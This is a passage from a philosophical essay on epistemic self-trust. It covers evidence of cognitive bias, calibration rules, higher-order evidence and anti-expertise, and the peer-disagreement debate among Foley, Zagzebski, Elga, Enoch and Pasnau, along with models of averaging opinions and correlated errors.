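Foley argues that because human minds are alike, a woman who trusts herself has some reason to trust strangers. The likeness can also count against her. If psychologists find that strangers make a certain mistake without noticing it, she has reason to think that she makes it too. The challenge to her self-trust runs as follows:

1. Studies show that most people make mistakes of a certain kind in certain conditions, and that they seldom notice.
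2. She is a person, and she often judges in those conditions.
3. So, unless she has evidence that she is an exception, she should expect to make these mistakes about as often as other people do.
4. Her impression that she is an exception is poor evidence, because most people have that impression.

An egotist could ignore the challenge, since she would have to rerun the studies herself before accepting the first step, but anyone who believes psychologists because of their training has to answer it. The third step applies BP2, the principle about features that explain reliability, to mistakes. It holds only if other people's mistakes come from something they share with the person judging her own reliability, such as ordinary human memory, and not from their lack of some training that she has had. The fourth step needs separate evidence.

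### Overconfidence, reasoning errors and the bias blind spot

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Psychologists measure it by asking people many questions, recording how sure they are of each answer, and plotting the share they get right at each level of confidence as a calibration curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, by the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, explains that very confident people tend to be overconfident. Eyewitnesses are an example, especially if they saw the crime under stress. But these averages come from tests in controlled settings, and the curves vary with people's traits, professional skills and circumstances. So the research supports the first step as a general tendency, but it doesn't provide a figure that everyone could subtract from their confidence.

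Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested people's reasoning as well as their opinions of it in two online experiments with Canadian and American adults. In the first, 653 people answered eight questions from a cognitive ability test, including number series and shapes to rotate. They got 37 per cent right on average, compared with the 17 per cent or so expected from guessing among six possible answers. In the second, 404 people got 53 per cent right on a partly different set of ten questions, so the failure rate depends a good deal on which questions the researchers choose.

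The second experiment also tested six biases by giving two groups different versions of the same tasks, and all six appeared. One was anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. The two groups' average estimates were about 190 and 845. The largest effect was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These comparisons show that the groups were biased on average, but not which members were biased. People who did better on the ability test showed less anchoring and belief bias, so some people do have evidence that they are partial exceptions. However, the people who did better were no less prone to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

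The fourth step relies on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to rate themselves as less biased than others. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). Participants read descriptions of biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures, and rated themselves less prone to them than other people, such as the average American. Other researchers repeated the study in 2021 and found the same tendency, with a large effect (a standardised difference of about 1.0). Unlike the original researchers, they also found a smaller difference for ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination.

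Mandel and colleagues found a blind spot for every bias they asked about, though the overall effect was smaller (about 0.4). On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the first experiment rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and the average respondent's at 4.73. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 per cent of people rate themselves better than average, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. About 58 per cent said it would match their own ratings, and 22.5 per cent said it would show them to be less biased than they had rated themselves. Only 19 per cent thought their own ratings were too favourable.

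The participants were themselves the survey respondents, so the two averages should have matched. The mismatch shows that the group made a mistake, but not whether people underrated their own bias or overrated everyone else's. Mandel and colleagues favour an explanation based on how researchers put the question. Participants read that people in general show a bias, and then rate the average person. They may accept this statement when rating others but not apply it to themselves, because it isn't about them in particular. As this explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings, and 74 per cent of participants put others above the middle of the scale while only 50 per cent put themselves there. So the blind spot may be partly a product of the questionnaire.

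A different result supports the fourth step better. In the second experiment, people who claimed a larger advantage over others in avoiding a particular bias were generally no less prone to it when tested. The exception was the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's judgement of their other qualities. The researchers used only one or two tasks for each bias, so they could have missed a weak connection. Still, feeling less biased than other people is very weak evidence of being so.

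### When a wrong answer seems obvious

A cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. The saucer costs 50p, but the answer that first comes to mind is £1, which would make the cup £11 and the pair £12.

Suppose 100 people try a problem like this and 70 get it wrong. Of those 70, 60 find their answer obvious, as do 27 of the 30 who get it right. So 60 of the 87 people who find their answer obvious are wrong. A woman who knows only these figures and finds her answer obvious should think there is a 69 per cent chance that she is wrong, compared with 70 per cent before she considered how obvious it seemed.

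She can learn almost nothing from the feeling because it is nearly as common with wrong answers (86 per cent) as with right ones (90 per cent). A useful warning signal would be common with wrong answers and rare with right ones. If 56 of the 70 people who were wrong had felt uneasy about their answer, but only 3 of the 30 who were right, an uneasy person would have a 95 per cent chance of being wrong (56 of 59), and a person who felt no unease a 34 per cent chance (14 of 41).

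People may have something like this signal in everyday life. The philosopher Shea finds it plausible that people's inferences come with feelings that roughly track how reliable each pattern of inference is. These feelings could track reliability for most inferences and still fail for the saucer, because the puzzle uses a pattern that normally works. The woman can't tell from the feeling alone which kind of problem she faces.

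A warning signal can come from a check as well as from a feeling, as when she puts her answer back into the puzzle to see whether the prices add up to £11. This still relies on her own arithmetic, but she is much less likely to go wrong adding 11 and 1 than she was when she jumped to her first answer. The check is useful because her answer will usually fail it if wrong and pass it if right.

### Whether people can learn to do better

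Foley devotes a chapter of his 2001 book to studies of this kind. According to Fricker, he concludes that at worst they show that people must learn to do better, and that people can. His remedy is self-monitoring, in which a person watches for the mistakes the studies describe and corrects them. He doesn't promise that this will work, and the chapter has sections on its limits and on the lack of guarantees.

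The monitoring has to use something other than the judgement it monitors. A doctor who has heard that he is unreliable can't show otherwise by reviewing his old cases and counting each diagnosis as correct if he still feels sure of it. That would be like Roxanne's test of her petrol gauge. He needs to check his diagnoses against what happened to the patients.

Fricker complains that Foley "does not worry enough" about the possibility that reflection will cast doubt on a person's methods instead of vindicating them. Whether she is right depends on what feedback is available. The saucer puzzle supports Foley, because anyone can check the solution and learn to distrust their first answer. An interviewer choosing between job applicants is in a worse position, because she sees how the people she hired turn out but never how the people she rejected would have done. If studies show that interviewers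 judge applicants badly, she may have no way to discover that she is an exception or to train herself to become one.

By Foley's standard, she should then stop relying on her impressions of applicants, because they would not survive her own criticism. The possibility that worries Fricker is therefore a consequence of Foley's theory, not an objection to it. But Fricker is right that Foley is too optimistic about how often reflection ends well. People who get little feedback should often expect reflection to end in distrust of a method they have used for years.

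### Evidence about one's own judgement

Studies of bias provide higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged the evidence rather than about the question itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, most of the literature discusses cases where such evidence defeats a belief, although it can also support one.

In a standard example, a pilot calculates in flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned destination. She then sees that she is at 10,500 feet, and remembers that lack of oxygen at such heights can impair people's reasoning before they notice anything wrong. Her altitude gives her reason to doubt her calculation, even though it has no bearing on how much fuel she has. Seeing fuel leak from the tank, by contrast, would give her evidence against the conclusion itself.

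David Christensen, who has used this example, points out that such evidence affects only the person it is about. A colleague on the ground who does the same sum from the same instrument readings has no reason to doubt the result. Similarly, if a doctor diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she has not slept for 36 hours, a rested colleague could justifiably reach the same diagnosis from the same tests. Self-doubt can therefore be a good reason to rely on somebody else, and the doctor should ask for that colleague's opinion.

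Philosophers disagree about what the pilot should believe if her sum was correct. Some think she should still believe she has enough fuel, because her evidence supports it and a rule of good reasoning applies even to someone with misleading evidence that she broke it. But she should also doubt that her evidence supports it, so she would have to think something like "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't show that I do." Richard Feldman argues that such a belief can't be both true and reasonable. Sophie Horowitz adds that the pilot would have to attribute her true belief to luck. If she suspected that a lack of oxygen had led her to it, she would have to be glad she was short of oxygen.

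Horowitz's point is a strong reason for the pilot to give up her belief until she has checked it, though she may then lose a belief she had reached correctly. González de Prado accepts this in *Dispossessing Defeat* and argues that a person who becomes cautious in such a case is still responding properly to her reasons, even though the doubt was misleading. That seems right for the pilot, since landing at the nearer airport will do her little harm.

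### Moving confidence to measured accuracy

Caution is a vague instruction, and Roush offers a precise one. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, treats a person's confidence rather like the reading of an instrument whose errors we can measure. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees whenever the temperature is 18, the sensible thing is to look at the thermometer and believe that it is 18. In the same way, a person should find out how often claims of a certain kind are true when she holds them with a certain confidence, and adopt that figure as her new confidence. In symbols, where P is her confidence in a claim q and PR is the objective probability:

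P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Under Roush's rule, if a person is confident in a claim to degree x, and claims like it are true with probability y when she is that confident, her confidence should be y. Roush derives the rule from the requirement that confidence obey the laws of probability, together with David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which people should match their confidence to what they take the objective chances to be. For example, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time should be 60 per cent confident that the next toss will land heads.

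Suppose a woman records her predictions about whether building jobs will finish on time. Of those she made with 90 per cent confidence, 75 per cent came true. Of those she made with 60 per cent confidence, 65 per cent came true. When she next feels 90 per cent sure that a job will finish on time, she should lower her confidence to 75 per cent, and when she feels 60 per cent sure, she should raise it to 65. Her assessment of the builders still matters, because it determines which correction applies.

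Roger White discusses a rule that a person's confidence in her conclusion should equal her expected reliability. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object with a case in which Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60 per cent confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60 per cent confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it.

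Their rule is fairer to Anton but no use to Ana, who thinks the evidence supports her conclusion and can't tell that it supports the opposite one. Roush's rule starts from the confidence Ana actually has, so she can follow it, though she will end up fairly confident of something false. Because she can follow it, Roush's rule is better advice for someone who may be mistaken. The choice between the two rules is much like the choice between Foley's standard and a more objective one.

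### Which record applies

The rule needs a figure for a person's accuracy, and there are usually several to choose from. For example, the woman with the saucer puzzle finds her answer obvious, and 31 per cent of the 87 people who also found theirs obvious were right. But she has got eight out of ten such puzzles right before. She may also be tired today, and may have done badly on the only two she tried when tired.

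The general figure is based on more people, but they may differ from her. Her own record is direct evidence of her accuracy, but ten puzzles is a small sample and two is a tiny one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of one person's accuracy on one subject in one set of circumstances.

She can combine the figures, but the result depends heavily on the weight she gives each. If she treats the general figure as worth ten earlier puzzles, she has the equivalent of about 11 right out of 20, or 56 per cent, so her answer is probably right. If she treats it as worth a hundred, she has 39 out of 110, or 35 per cent, and her answer is probably wrong. The right weight depends on how much people differ in their ability at such puzzles, and she can't get evidence of that by examining her own mind.

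In *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, Roush (2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about one's accuracy. Suppose the woman with the building predictions has changed jobs and is 90 per cent confident in a new prediction. She thinks it equally likely that her old record still applies, making her right 75 per cent of the time, and that she is now perfectly calibrated, making her right 90 per cent of the time. Her confidence should be the average, 82.5 per cent. This handles her uncertainty once she has put a figure on it, but choosing the figure is another judgement in which she could favour herself. Someone who has just learned that people are overconfident can easily decide that the finding applies only to people without her experience. It would be sensible to decide which record counts before seeing what each one would imply.

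### Whether correction ever stops

After the woman corrects her confidence from 90 to 75 per cent, she might check her record again and find that only 65 per cent of the predictions she made at 75 per cent came true. If she moves to 65, she may find that she has to correct that figure too. David Hume thought that someone who kept estimating the chance of error in her previous estimate would end up with no belief at all.

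Roush claims to have a principled way of knowing when to stop second-guessing oneself, and there are good reasons to think that one correction is normally enough. The woman's record covers her uncorrected judgements. Jobs that first struck her as 90 per cent likely to finish on time, as this one did, do so in 75 per cent of cases, so 75 is already the accurate figure. The 65 per cent figure applies to jobs that first struck her as 75 per cent likely. She would need to correct her estimate again only if she got new evidence, for example if she found after a year that just 70 per cent of the predictions she had corrected to 75 came true.

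Hume's worry also assumes that each new doubt lowers confidence, but doubt about an estimate should lower it only when there is reason to think the estimate is too high. Suppose someone predicts that a job will finish on time, and she is unsure whether her accuracy is 70, 75 or 80 per cent, all equally likely. The average is still 75, so she is less sure of the figure but no less sure that the job will finish on time. She can also ask whether she kept the record properly or added it up correctly, but at some point she has to trust her own memory and arithmetic without further proof, as everyone does.

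### Why total self-doubt undercuts itself

Suppose the woman reads so many studies of bias that she decides to distrust all her faculties. She had to use her eyes to read the studies, her memory to connect them and her reasoning to see what follows. If she distrusts all of these, she has no reason to accept the studies, and so no reason for her distrust. Also, psychologists can show that 70 people got a puzzle wrong only if somebody can get it right, so their results can't show that human reasoning is bad throughout.

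This shows that she can't reasonably settle into total distrust of herself based on evidence she accepts only because she trusts herself. It doesn't prove that her faculties are reliable, and it doesn't refute Foley's sceptic, who assumes their reliability only for the sake of argument.

Local self-doubt doesn't have this problem, because she can support it with faculties she still trusts. She can distrust her first answers to price puzzles because she has checked them by addition, or her memory for names because people keep correcting her. Socrates doubted that he knew what virtue was, but not his ability to ask about it and assess the answers, so his doubt helped him inquire. Even a broad doubt can be local. Someone who distrusts all her judgements of probability can use written methods or ask a statistician, as long as she trusts herself to follow the method or recognise the statistician.

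Even local doubt has a limit. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth well, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They think the two discoveries call for very different responses. On a question with two possible answers, someone who is right half the time should ignore her impression, while someone who is right only 30 per cent of the time should believe the opposite with 70 per cent confidence.

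Their example of mere unreliability is a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He thinks a student's name is Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. If he was 99 per cent sure of "Sarah", and the remark is twenty times as likely if he is wrong, he should still be about 83 per cent sure. If he had already allowed for his failing memory and was only 90 per cent sure, he should drop to about 31 per cent. Roush objects that this explains how he should treat the remark once he has lowered his confidence, but not why he should have lowered it to 90 per cent. Under her own rule, he should do so if, say, 90 per cent of the names he remembers with near certainty turn out to be right.

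It is harder to believe that one is anti-reliable. An anti-expert about a claim believes it when it is false and doesn't believe it when it is true. If a woman believes that a bridge is open, knows that she believes this, and also believes that she is an anti-expert about it, her beliefs are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the bridge is not open.

1. An anti-expert who believes that the bridge is open is mistaken, so she should conclude that it is closed. This contradicts her belief that it is open.
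2. If she therefore stops believing that it is open, she becomes someone who doesn't believe it. An anti-expert who doesn't believe it is again mistaken, so she should conclude that the bridge is open.
3. Whichever attitude she takes, her belief that she is an anti-expert tells her to give it up.

So if her beliefs are consistent and she knows what they are, she can't believe that she is an anti-expert about the bridge. Egan and Elga also prove limits on how far a person can reasonably think herself mistaken about a whole subject. For example, suppose she answers ten yes-or-no questions by choosing whichever answer she finds more likely. She must then be at least 50 per cent confident of each answer, so she should expect at least five to be right. If she comes to think that eight are wrong, she should change her answers, and she will then no longer expect most of them to be wrong.

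Egan and Elga conclude that evidence of anti-expertise should lead a person to believe that she has been an anti-expert and to revise her beliefs. Roush replies that a fault that belongs only to a past self gives the present self no reason to change anything. This reply overlooks that a person can distinguish her first reactions from her settled beliefs. The belief "My first answers to price puzzles are usually wrong" is about how her mind works now, so it gives her a reason to reject the answer that has just occurred to her. She can believe this for years without contradiction, as long as she doesn't adopt those first answers as beliefs.

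*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) goes further and describes cases where believing that they are anti-experts makes real people more rational. This is compatible with the proof, which applies to people who are consistent and know their own beliefs. A man who keeps feeling sure, mistakenly, that his friends are angry with him may do well to tell himself that he is always wrong about this. He contradicts himself each time he feels sure again, but telling himself this may also stop him from acting on the feeling, for example by sending a letter he has just written.

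## When people one trusts disagree

A gardener in Oklahoma believes that Japanese garden trees need shade in the afternoon. A friend whose judgement she trusts believes that they need full sun. Zagzebski uses this example to illustrate a difficulty that the consistency arguments create. The gardener's trust in her friend grew out of her trust in herself, and now she can't act on both. If we adapt Orozco and King's restatement of Zagzebski's 2012 account to this case, the gardener accepts four claims:

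1. The trees need afternoon shade.
2. Her friend is as conscientious as she is, and he believes that they don't.
3. Because he is like her in this way, she has prima facie reason to trust him.
4. She has prima facie reason to trust herself.

The claims don't contradict one another, because prima facie trust can give way to other reasons. But she can't believe both that the trees need shade and that they don't, and the consistency arguments don't settle which trust should give way.

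### Foley's rule

Foley answers that her own contrary opinion can defeat the presumption in her friend's favour. She thinks the trees need shade, so in her view he is wrong about this question, which gives her a reason not to rely on him about it unless she has reason to think he is better placed than she is, perhaps because he ran a nursery for twenty years. Other people's opinions therefore have most influence where a person has no opinion of her own. Fricker rejects much of Foley's argument but approves of his treatment of disagreement. Similarly, she thinks people should give up a firm opinion only in deference to someone more expert.

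The rule seems to favour whoever applies it. The friend can apply it too, so each of them will keep their own opinion and discount the other's, although at least one of them is wrong. The gardener discounts her friend's opinion because of the belief he disputes. If the similarity of their minds gave her as much reason to trust his judgement as her own before they spoke, it is hard to see why his opinion should count for less once it differs from hers.

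The order in which she hears things also matters. Suppose a stranger tells her that a lake freezes in most winters, and she believes him because she has no opinion about it. The next day another stranger tells her that it never freezes. If her new opinion defeats the presumption in favour of the second stranger, she will go on believing the first, but she would have believed that the lake never freezes if she had met them in the other order.

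Foley can avoid this result if the support behind her opinion defeats her reason to trust someone who disagrees. Her view of the lake rests on one stranger's word, so it can't outweigh another stranger's. Her view of the trees may rest on ten years of growing them, which is a good reason to keep it. Foley also writes that conflicts with other people raise questions about self-trust like those raised by evidence of the mistakes people generally make, so he doesn't think she can simply ignore her friend. But on this account, the fact that the opinion is hers plays no part in the defeat.

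### Zagzebski's rule

Zagzebski thinks the gardener should resolve the conflict in favour of whatever she trusts most on reflection. If that is her own belief about the trees, she should keep it. If she trusts her friend's judgement more, she should adopt his belief. She should suspend judgement only if she trusts the principle of trust (that her reasons for trusting herself apply to many others too) more than either of the conflicting beliefs. Zagzebski doubts that this is common.

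How much a person trusts a belief also depends on what else she would have to change if she gave it up. Zagzebski admits that she knows little about interpreting the Bible, so if an expert she trusts read a passage of the Gospels differently, she would probably change her mind, and the rest of her religion would stay the same. But her central religious beliefs are connected to many emotions, experiences and loyalties, and giving up one of these beliefs might mean giving up the whole network. She accepts that it would still be reasonable for a Christian to convert if she admired a devout Hindu and trusted that admiration more than the whole of her Christian life, though she expects such cases to be rare.

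This rule doesn't distinguish the gardener's own opinion from other people's, so it favours her less openly than Foley's does. But it can still favour her through the way she measures trust. Her confidence in her own belief is vivid to her but, as with the cup and saucer, that may be no sign that she is right. Giving weight to networks of beliefs, as Zagzebski does, raises a similar problem. The beliefs connected to a disputed one are evidence for it if they have separate support. But if the person took them all from the same source, they may all be wrong together, and the difficulty of giving them up is no evidence that they are true.

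Orozco and King press a related objection. Zagzebski considers it extreme either to give the other person's opinion no weight in a disagreement or to give it as much weight as one's own. She calls a compromise between these positions "actually hopeless" because she thinks nobody has an argument for it except the wish to avoid the extremes. Orozco and King reply that the total evidence view is a principled compromise. On this view, what the gardener should believe depends on both the evidence about the trees and the evidence about who believes what. If her evidence about the trees is very strong, she may reasonably keep her belief while still counting her friend's opinion against it.

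Orozco and King also think that Zagzebski's rule is itself a compromise, though one that leans towards egoism. Under the rule, the same person in the same disagreement could rationally keep her belief or drop it, depending on where her trust happens to fall. What the evidence supports has no separate role. Zagzebski could answer that a conscientious person's trust follows the evidence, but then her rule differs little from the view that Orozco and King prefer.

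### Elga's argument for equal weight

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should not favour their own opinions at all when they disagree with someone they count as an epistemic peer. A woman counts her friend as a peer about a question if she thinks that, were they to disagree about it, they would be equally likely to be mistaken. Elga's equal weight view is that she should still think so once they actually disagree.

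His argument starts with two friends watching a horse race. They consider themselves equally good at judging races. One becomes confident that horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that it was horse B. Suppose that the first friend could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she is right:

1. She would then have some evidence that she judged this race correctly and her friend didn't, and so some evidence that she is the better judge.
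2. If they disagreed about twenty races, she would expect to be right about fourteen of them. Treating the races as separate, she should be about 95 per cent sure that she had been right more often than her friend.
3. She would have reached this conclusion without learning the official result of a single race.
4. That is absurd, so she can't reasonably give her own opinion the extra weight.

Someone who gives their own opinion more weight than a peer's could conclude, merely from their disagreements, that they are the better judge. Elga calls this bootstrapping, and Roxanne made the same mistake when she checked her petrol gauge against its own readings. A similar argument rules out giving one's own opinion less weight than a peer's.

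The argument also applies to the view that a person may stand firm if she has judged the evidence correctly, as Anton did and Ana didn't. Even if the first friend is much better at judging races, she can't find this out by comparing her verdicts with the other's.

Elga's full statement of the equal weight view is that a person's probability that she is right should equal the probability she would have given this beforehand, supposing that a disagreement arose in circumstances like these. This need not be 50 per cent. If she was 80 per cent confident beforehand that her friend would be the mistaken one in any disagreement they had in very hot weather, because he can't think straight in the heat, she should be 80 per cent confident of it when such a disagreement occurs. Elga also considers a case of David Christensen's in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one works out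 a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first would have expected beforehand to be right in a disagreement where the other's answer struck her as insane, so she can favour her own. But if she learns that her answer strikes him as equally insane, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such cases before, her confidence should be 50 per cent.

The same formula covers people she considers better or worse judges than herself. It doesn't in general tell her to average her probability with theirs, although readers often interpret the view that way. In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) examined several ways of stating the view as a rule about probabilities and concluded that the most obvious ones are untenable by Bayesian standards.

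### Whether equal weight leaves people with any opinions

Most people know thoughtful, well-informed people who disagree with them about politics and morality. If they had to give all of these opinions equal weight, it seems they would have to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. Elga answers that people seldom count such opponents as peers in his sense. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If Ann thought Beth was wrong often enough on related questions, Beth's disagreement should make Ann more confident.

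This looks like Foley's rule on a larger scale, because Ann discounts Beth for having opinions that Ann rejects. Elga considers the objection that Ann should set aside all the related questions and then ask how good a judge Beth is. He replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion about how good a judge Beth is. She may think Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but she would need the views she has set aside to decide whether those abilities help anyone judge moral questions.

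If this is right, the equal weight view gives no definite verdict about Ann's wider disagreement with Beth. It therefore doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement, but it doesn't give her a reason to be confident either. Universalists would say that Ann still has some reason to trust Beth, since she knows that Beth has a similar mind and formed her opinions in a similar world. Elga himself refers to Foley's argument on this point. But on a question like abortion, similar faculties give Ann little reason to think Beth as good a judge as she is, and equally little reason to think well of her own judgement.

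Elga concedes that his view still requires people to defer much more than they do. If Ann agreed with someone about most political questions and disagreed only about abortion and a few related matters, she would have to take that person's opinion seriously.

The equal weight view also applies to itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it seems obliged to become less confident in it and follow some other rule. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, agrees that a rule that requires people to give ground on every question can give incoherent advice about how to handle disagreement. He concludes that people should give ground on many matters but not on disagreement itself. This exception is defensible, though it may look like special pleading, because any complete rule for forming beliefs would give incompatible instructions about the same case if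 it sometimes required people to replace it with a rival rule. But the exception means that people who accept the equal weight view have to stand firm against their peers on at least one philosophical question.

### Enoch and the limits of treating oneself as an instrument

In a 2010 reply to the equal weight view, David Enoch argued that nobody can treat herself as just one more instrument for finding the truth, or "truthometer". When two equally good thermometers disagree, the person reading them has no reason to prefer either, but she isn't one of the thermometers. When the gardener decides how much her friend's opinion is worth, she has to use her own judgement about him, herself and what follows. Even if she gives their opinions equal weight, she does so because that seems right to her.

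Enoch agrees that it would be indefensible for her to side with herself because the opinion is hers. She might instead do so because the leaves scorched in full sun last July, which convinces her that the trees need shade. She may foresee that her own view will end up counting for more with her than her friend's, but her reason for holding it is the scorched leaves. If she is right about the leaves, she can also reasonably conclude that her friend is a slightly worse judge of trees than she had thought. Enoch doesn't find this conclusion absurd, because she drew it from evidence about trees.

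He is right that people can't hand over the final judgement to someone else, but this doesn't settle how much weight that judgement should give to their own opinions. A wine merchant can use her own judgement to conclude that her palate deserves half as much weight as her partner's. The same point limits what Wedgwood's asymmetry can show.

The scorched leaves are a better reason to stand firm if the friend doesn't know about them. But he may know something that she doesn't, such as that the trees were short of water that month. If they still disagree after each has heard everything the other has to say, both have already taken the leaves into account. The horse race is even less favourable to Enoch, since the first friend has only her impression that horse A won, and the other's impression is just as strong. Elga's argument therefore works best where people can't say much in support of what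 they think.

### Pasnau and the value of thinking for oneself

Robert Pasnau thinks the equal weight view may well be right about what is rational in many disagreements, but that its critics are also right to find its consequences undesirable. He explains this by arguing that self-trust has a value of its own. Moral philosophers have argued that someone who does the right thing only because an expert told her to falls short of an ideal, since she doesn't act on the reasons that make it right. Pasnau extends this idea to belief in general. A gardener who always adopted the majority view of her gardening club might have more true beliefs about plants, but she would lose the value of trusting her own judgment.

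Pasnau also argues that evidence alone can't determine what people believe. Suppose the gardener's evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the trees need shade. Whether she should believe it outright depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with having no opinion, and he thinks some further value has to settle that. Self-trust could be one such value. He suggests that it can even affect what people know. A mathematician may have a correct proof and keep believing the result after equally able colleagues insist that she made a mistake. On Pasnau's account, she may be less than rational and still know that the result is true.

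Fricker requires reasons for belief to bear on truth, which counts against using the value of trusting oneself as evidence, and Pasnau doesn't use it that way. But then that value can't help the gardener decide whether to move the trees. If being in the wrong place will kill them, the value of trusting herself is a poor reason to leave them where they are.

She can also keep most of what Pasnau values without being more confident than her evidence allows. She can work out her own answer, explain it to her friend and look for the flaw in his, while thinking it equally likely that he is right. Scientists and philosophers often defend positions in this way. She would lose the conviction that usually goes with a defence, and some people may find it hard to keep working on a view they think has only an even chance of being true.

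### Repeated averaging

Averaging is a simple way to give other people's opinions weight. In 1981 the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner published a model of what happens if people average their opinions repeatedly. Fricker counts Lehrer, along with Foley and Zagzebski, among those who derive trust in others from self-trust.

In the model, each person divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, themselves included, according to how good a judge they think each person is. Each person then uses their own weights to average everyone's probabilities, adopts the result as their new probability, and repeats this with the new figures. Suppose A gives 0.7 to herself and 0.3 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to himself. A starts 90 per cent confident that a job will finish on time, and B starts at 20 per cent. In the first round A moves to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 ×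 0.2 = 0.69, and B moves to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.589 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The gap shrinks to three-tenths of its previous size in each round, and both people's opinions approach 0.6, which is four-sevenths of A's starting opinion plus three-sevenths of B's. A has more influence because B gives her opinion a weight of 0.4, while she gives his only 0.3.

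Lehrer and Wagner justify repeating the averaging with a kind of consistency argument. If A still thinks that B deserves some weight after the first round but ignores his new opinion, she is treating him as if he deserved none. So people who respect one another's judgement, even slightly, and who act on that respect consistently will end up agreeing.

The argument assumes that the weights stay the same from round to round, or at least that people never stop giving one another weight. That is doubtful. A had reason to listen to B because he had thought about the job separately. By the second round, his opinion is partly based on her own first opinion, so she can reasonably give it less weight without thinking any less of him. The model also assumes that A and B don't learn anything new about the job.

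Averaging also can't give a result outside the range of the original opinions. Suppose two people are each right 80 per cent of the time about whether jobs finish on time, their mistakes are unrelated, and an on-time finish is as likely as not before considering their predictions. If both predict that a job will finish on time, the odds that it will are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, because each opinion is separate evidence. Averaging their two 80 per cent estimates still gives 80 per cent.

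The people in the group set the weights, so nothing in the model prevents anyone from favouring herself. If A and B each gave themselves a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, they would still meet halfway, at 0.55, but more slowly. If A gave herself 0.95 and B kept his original weights, A would have eight-ninths of the influence, and both would finish at about 0.82. A group that averages in this way will therefore reach agreement, but it will be close to the opinion of whoever trusts her own judgement most, whether or not she is right to.

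### Why similarity makes agreement less informative

Elga rejects the complaint that a person's own careful thinking should count for more than one part in a hundred when she knows 99 peers who have considered the same question. He argues that if someone gets one answer to an arithmetic problem and 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic all get another, she should be extremely confident that they are right, provided they reached their answers independently.

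The arguments for trusting others make this hard to satisfy. A person has reason to trust people whose minds and upbringing resemble hers, but people like that also tend to make the same mistakes. We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, such as the weight of a pig, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them correlate at r. Here r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If the variance (the average squared error) of each estimate is v, the variance of the group's average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m people with unrelated errors has a variance of v/m. By setting these equal, we find how many unrelated people the group is worth:

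m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 people are worth 100/50.5, or about two, unrelated people. Adding more people hardly helps, because a group of any size is worth at most 1/r unrelated people, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 100 people are worth only about nine.

Correlated errors don't by themselves entitle a person to give her own opinion more weight. If her errors correlate with the other 99 people's as much as theirs do with one another's, the best average still gives her estimate a hundredth of the weight, though she should have less confidence in that average. If her errors are unrelated to theirs, her estimate should get about a third of the weight, because the average of the 99 is only about as accurate as the average of two independent people like her. So evidence that she reached her opinion separately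 and is as good a judge as they are could justify her in standing out against a crowd.

The formula applies exactly to averages of numerical estimates but only roughly to yes-or-no opinions, and it needs a value for r, which people seldom know. Still, it changes what the consistency arguments can achieve. Foley's argument from shared influence gives the gardener most reason to trust people who had the same teachers. But if they all agree with her that the trees need shade, she has learned little, because one mistaken teacher could have misled them all. Agreement from an equally competent gardener from Kyoto would be stronger evidence. If a fellow pupil disagrees with her, a teacher's mistake is unlikely to be the reason. One of them has probably misremembered the lesson or noticed something new, and it would be worth finding out which.

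### What people do with advice

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to other people's opinions. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is the change in the participant's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the other person's. For example, someone who dates a historical event to 1850, sees the answer 1870 and changes theirs to 1856 has given the advice a weight of 30 per cent.

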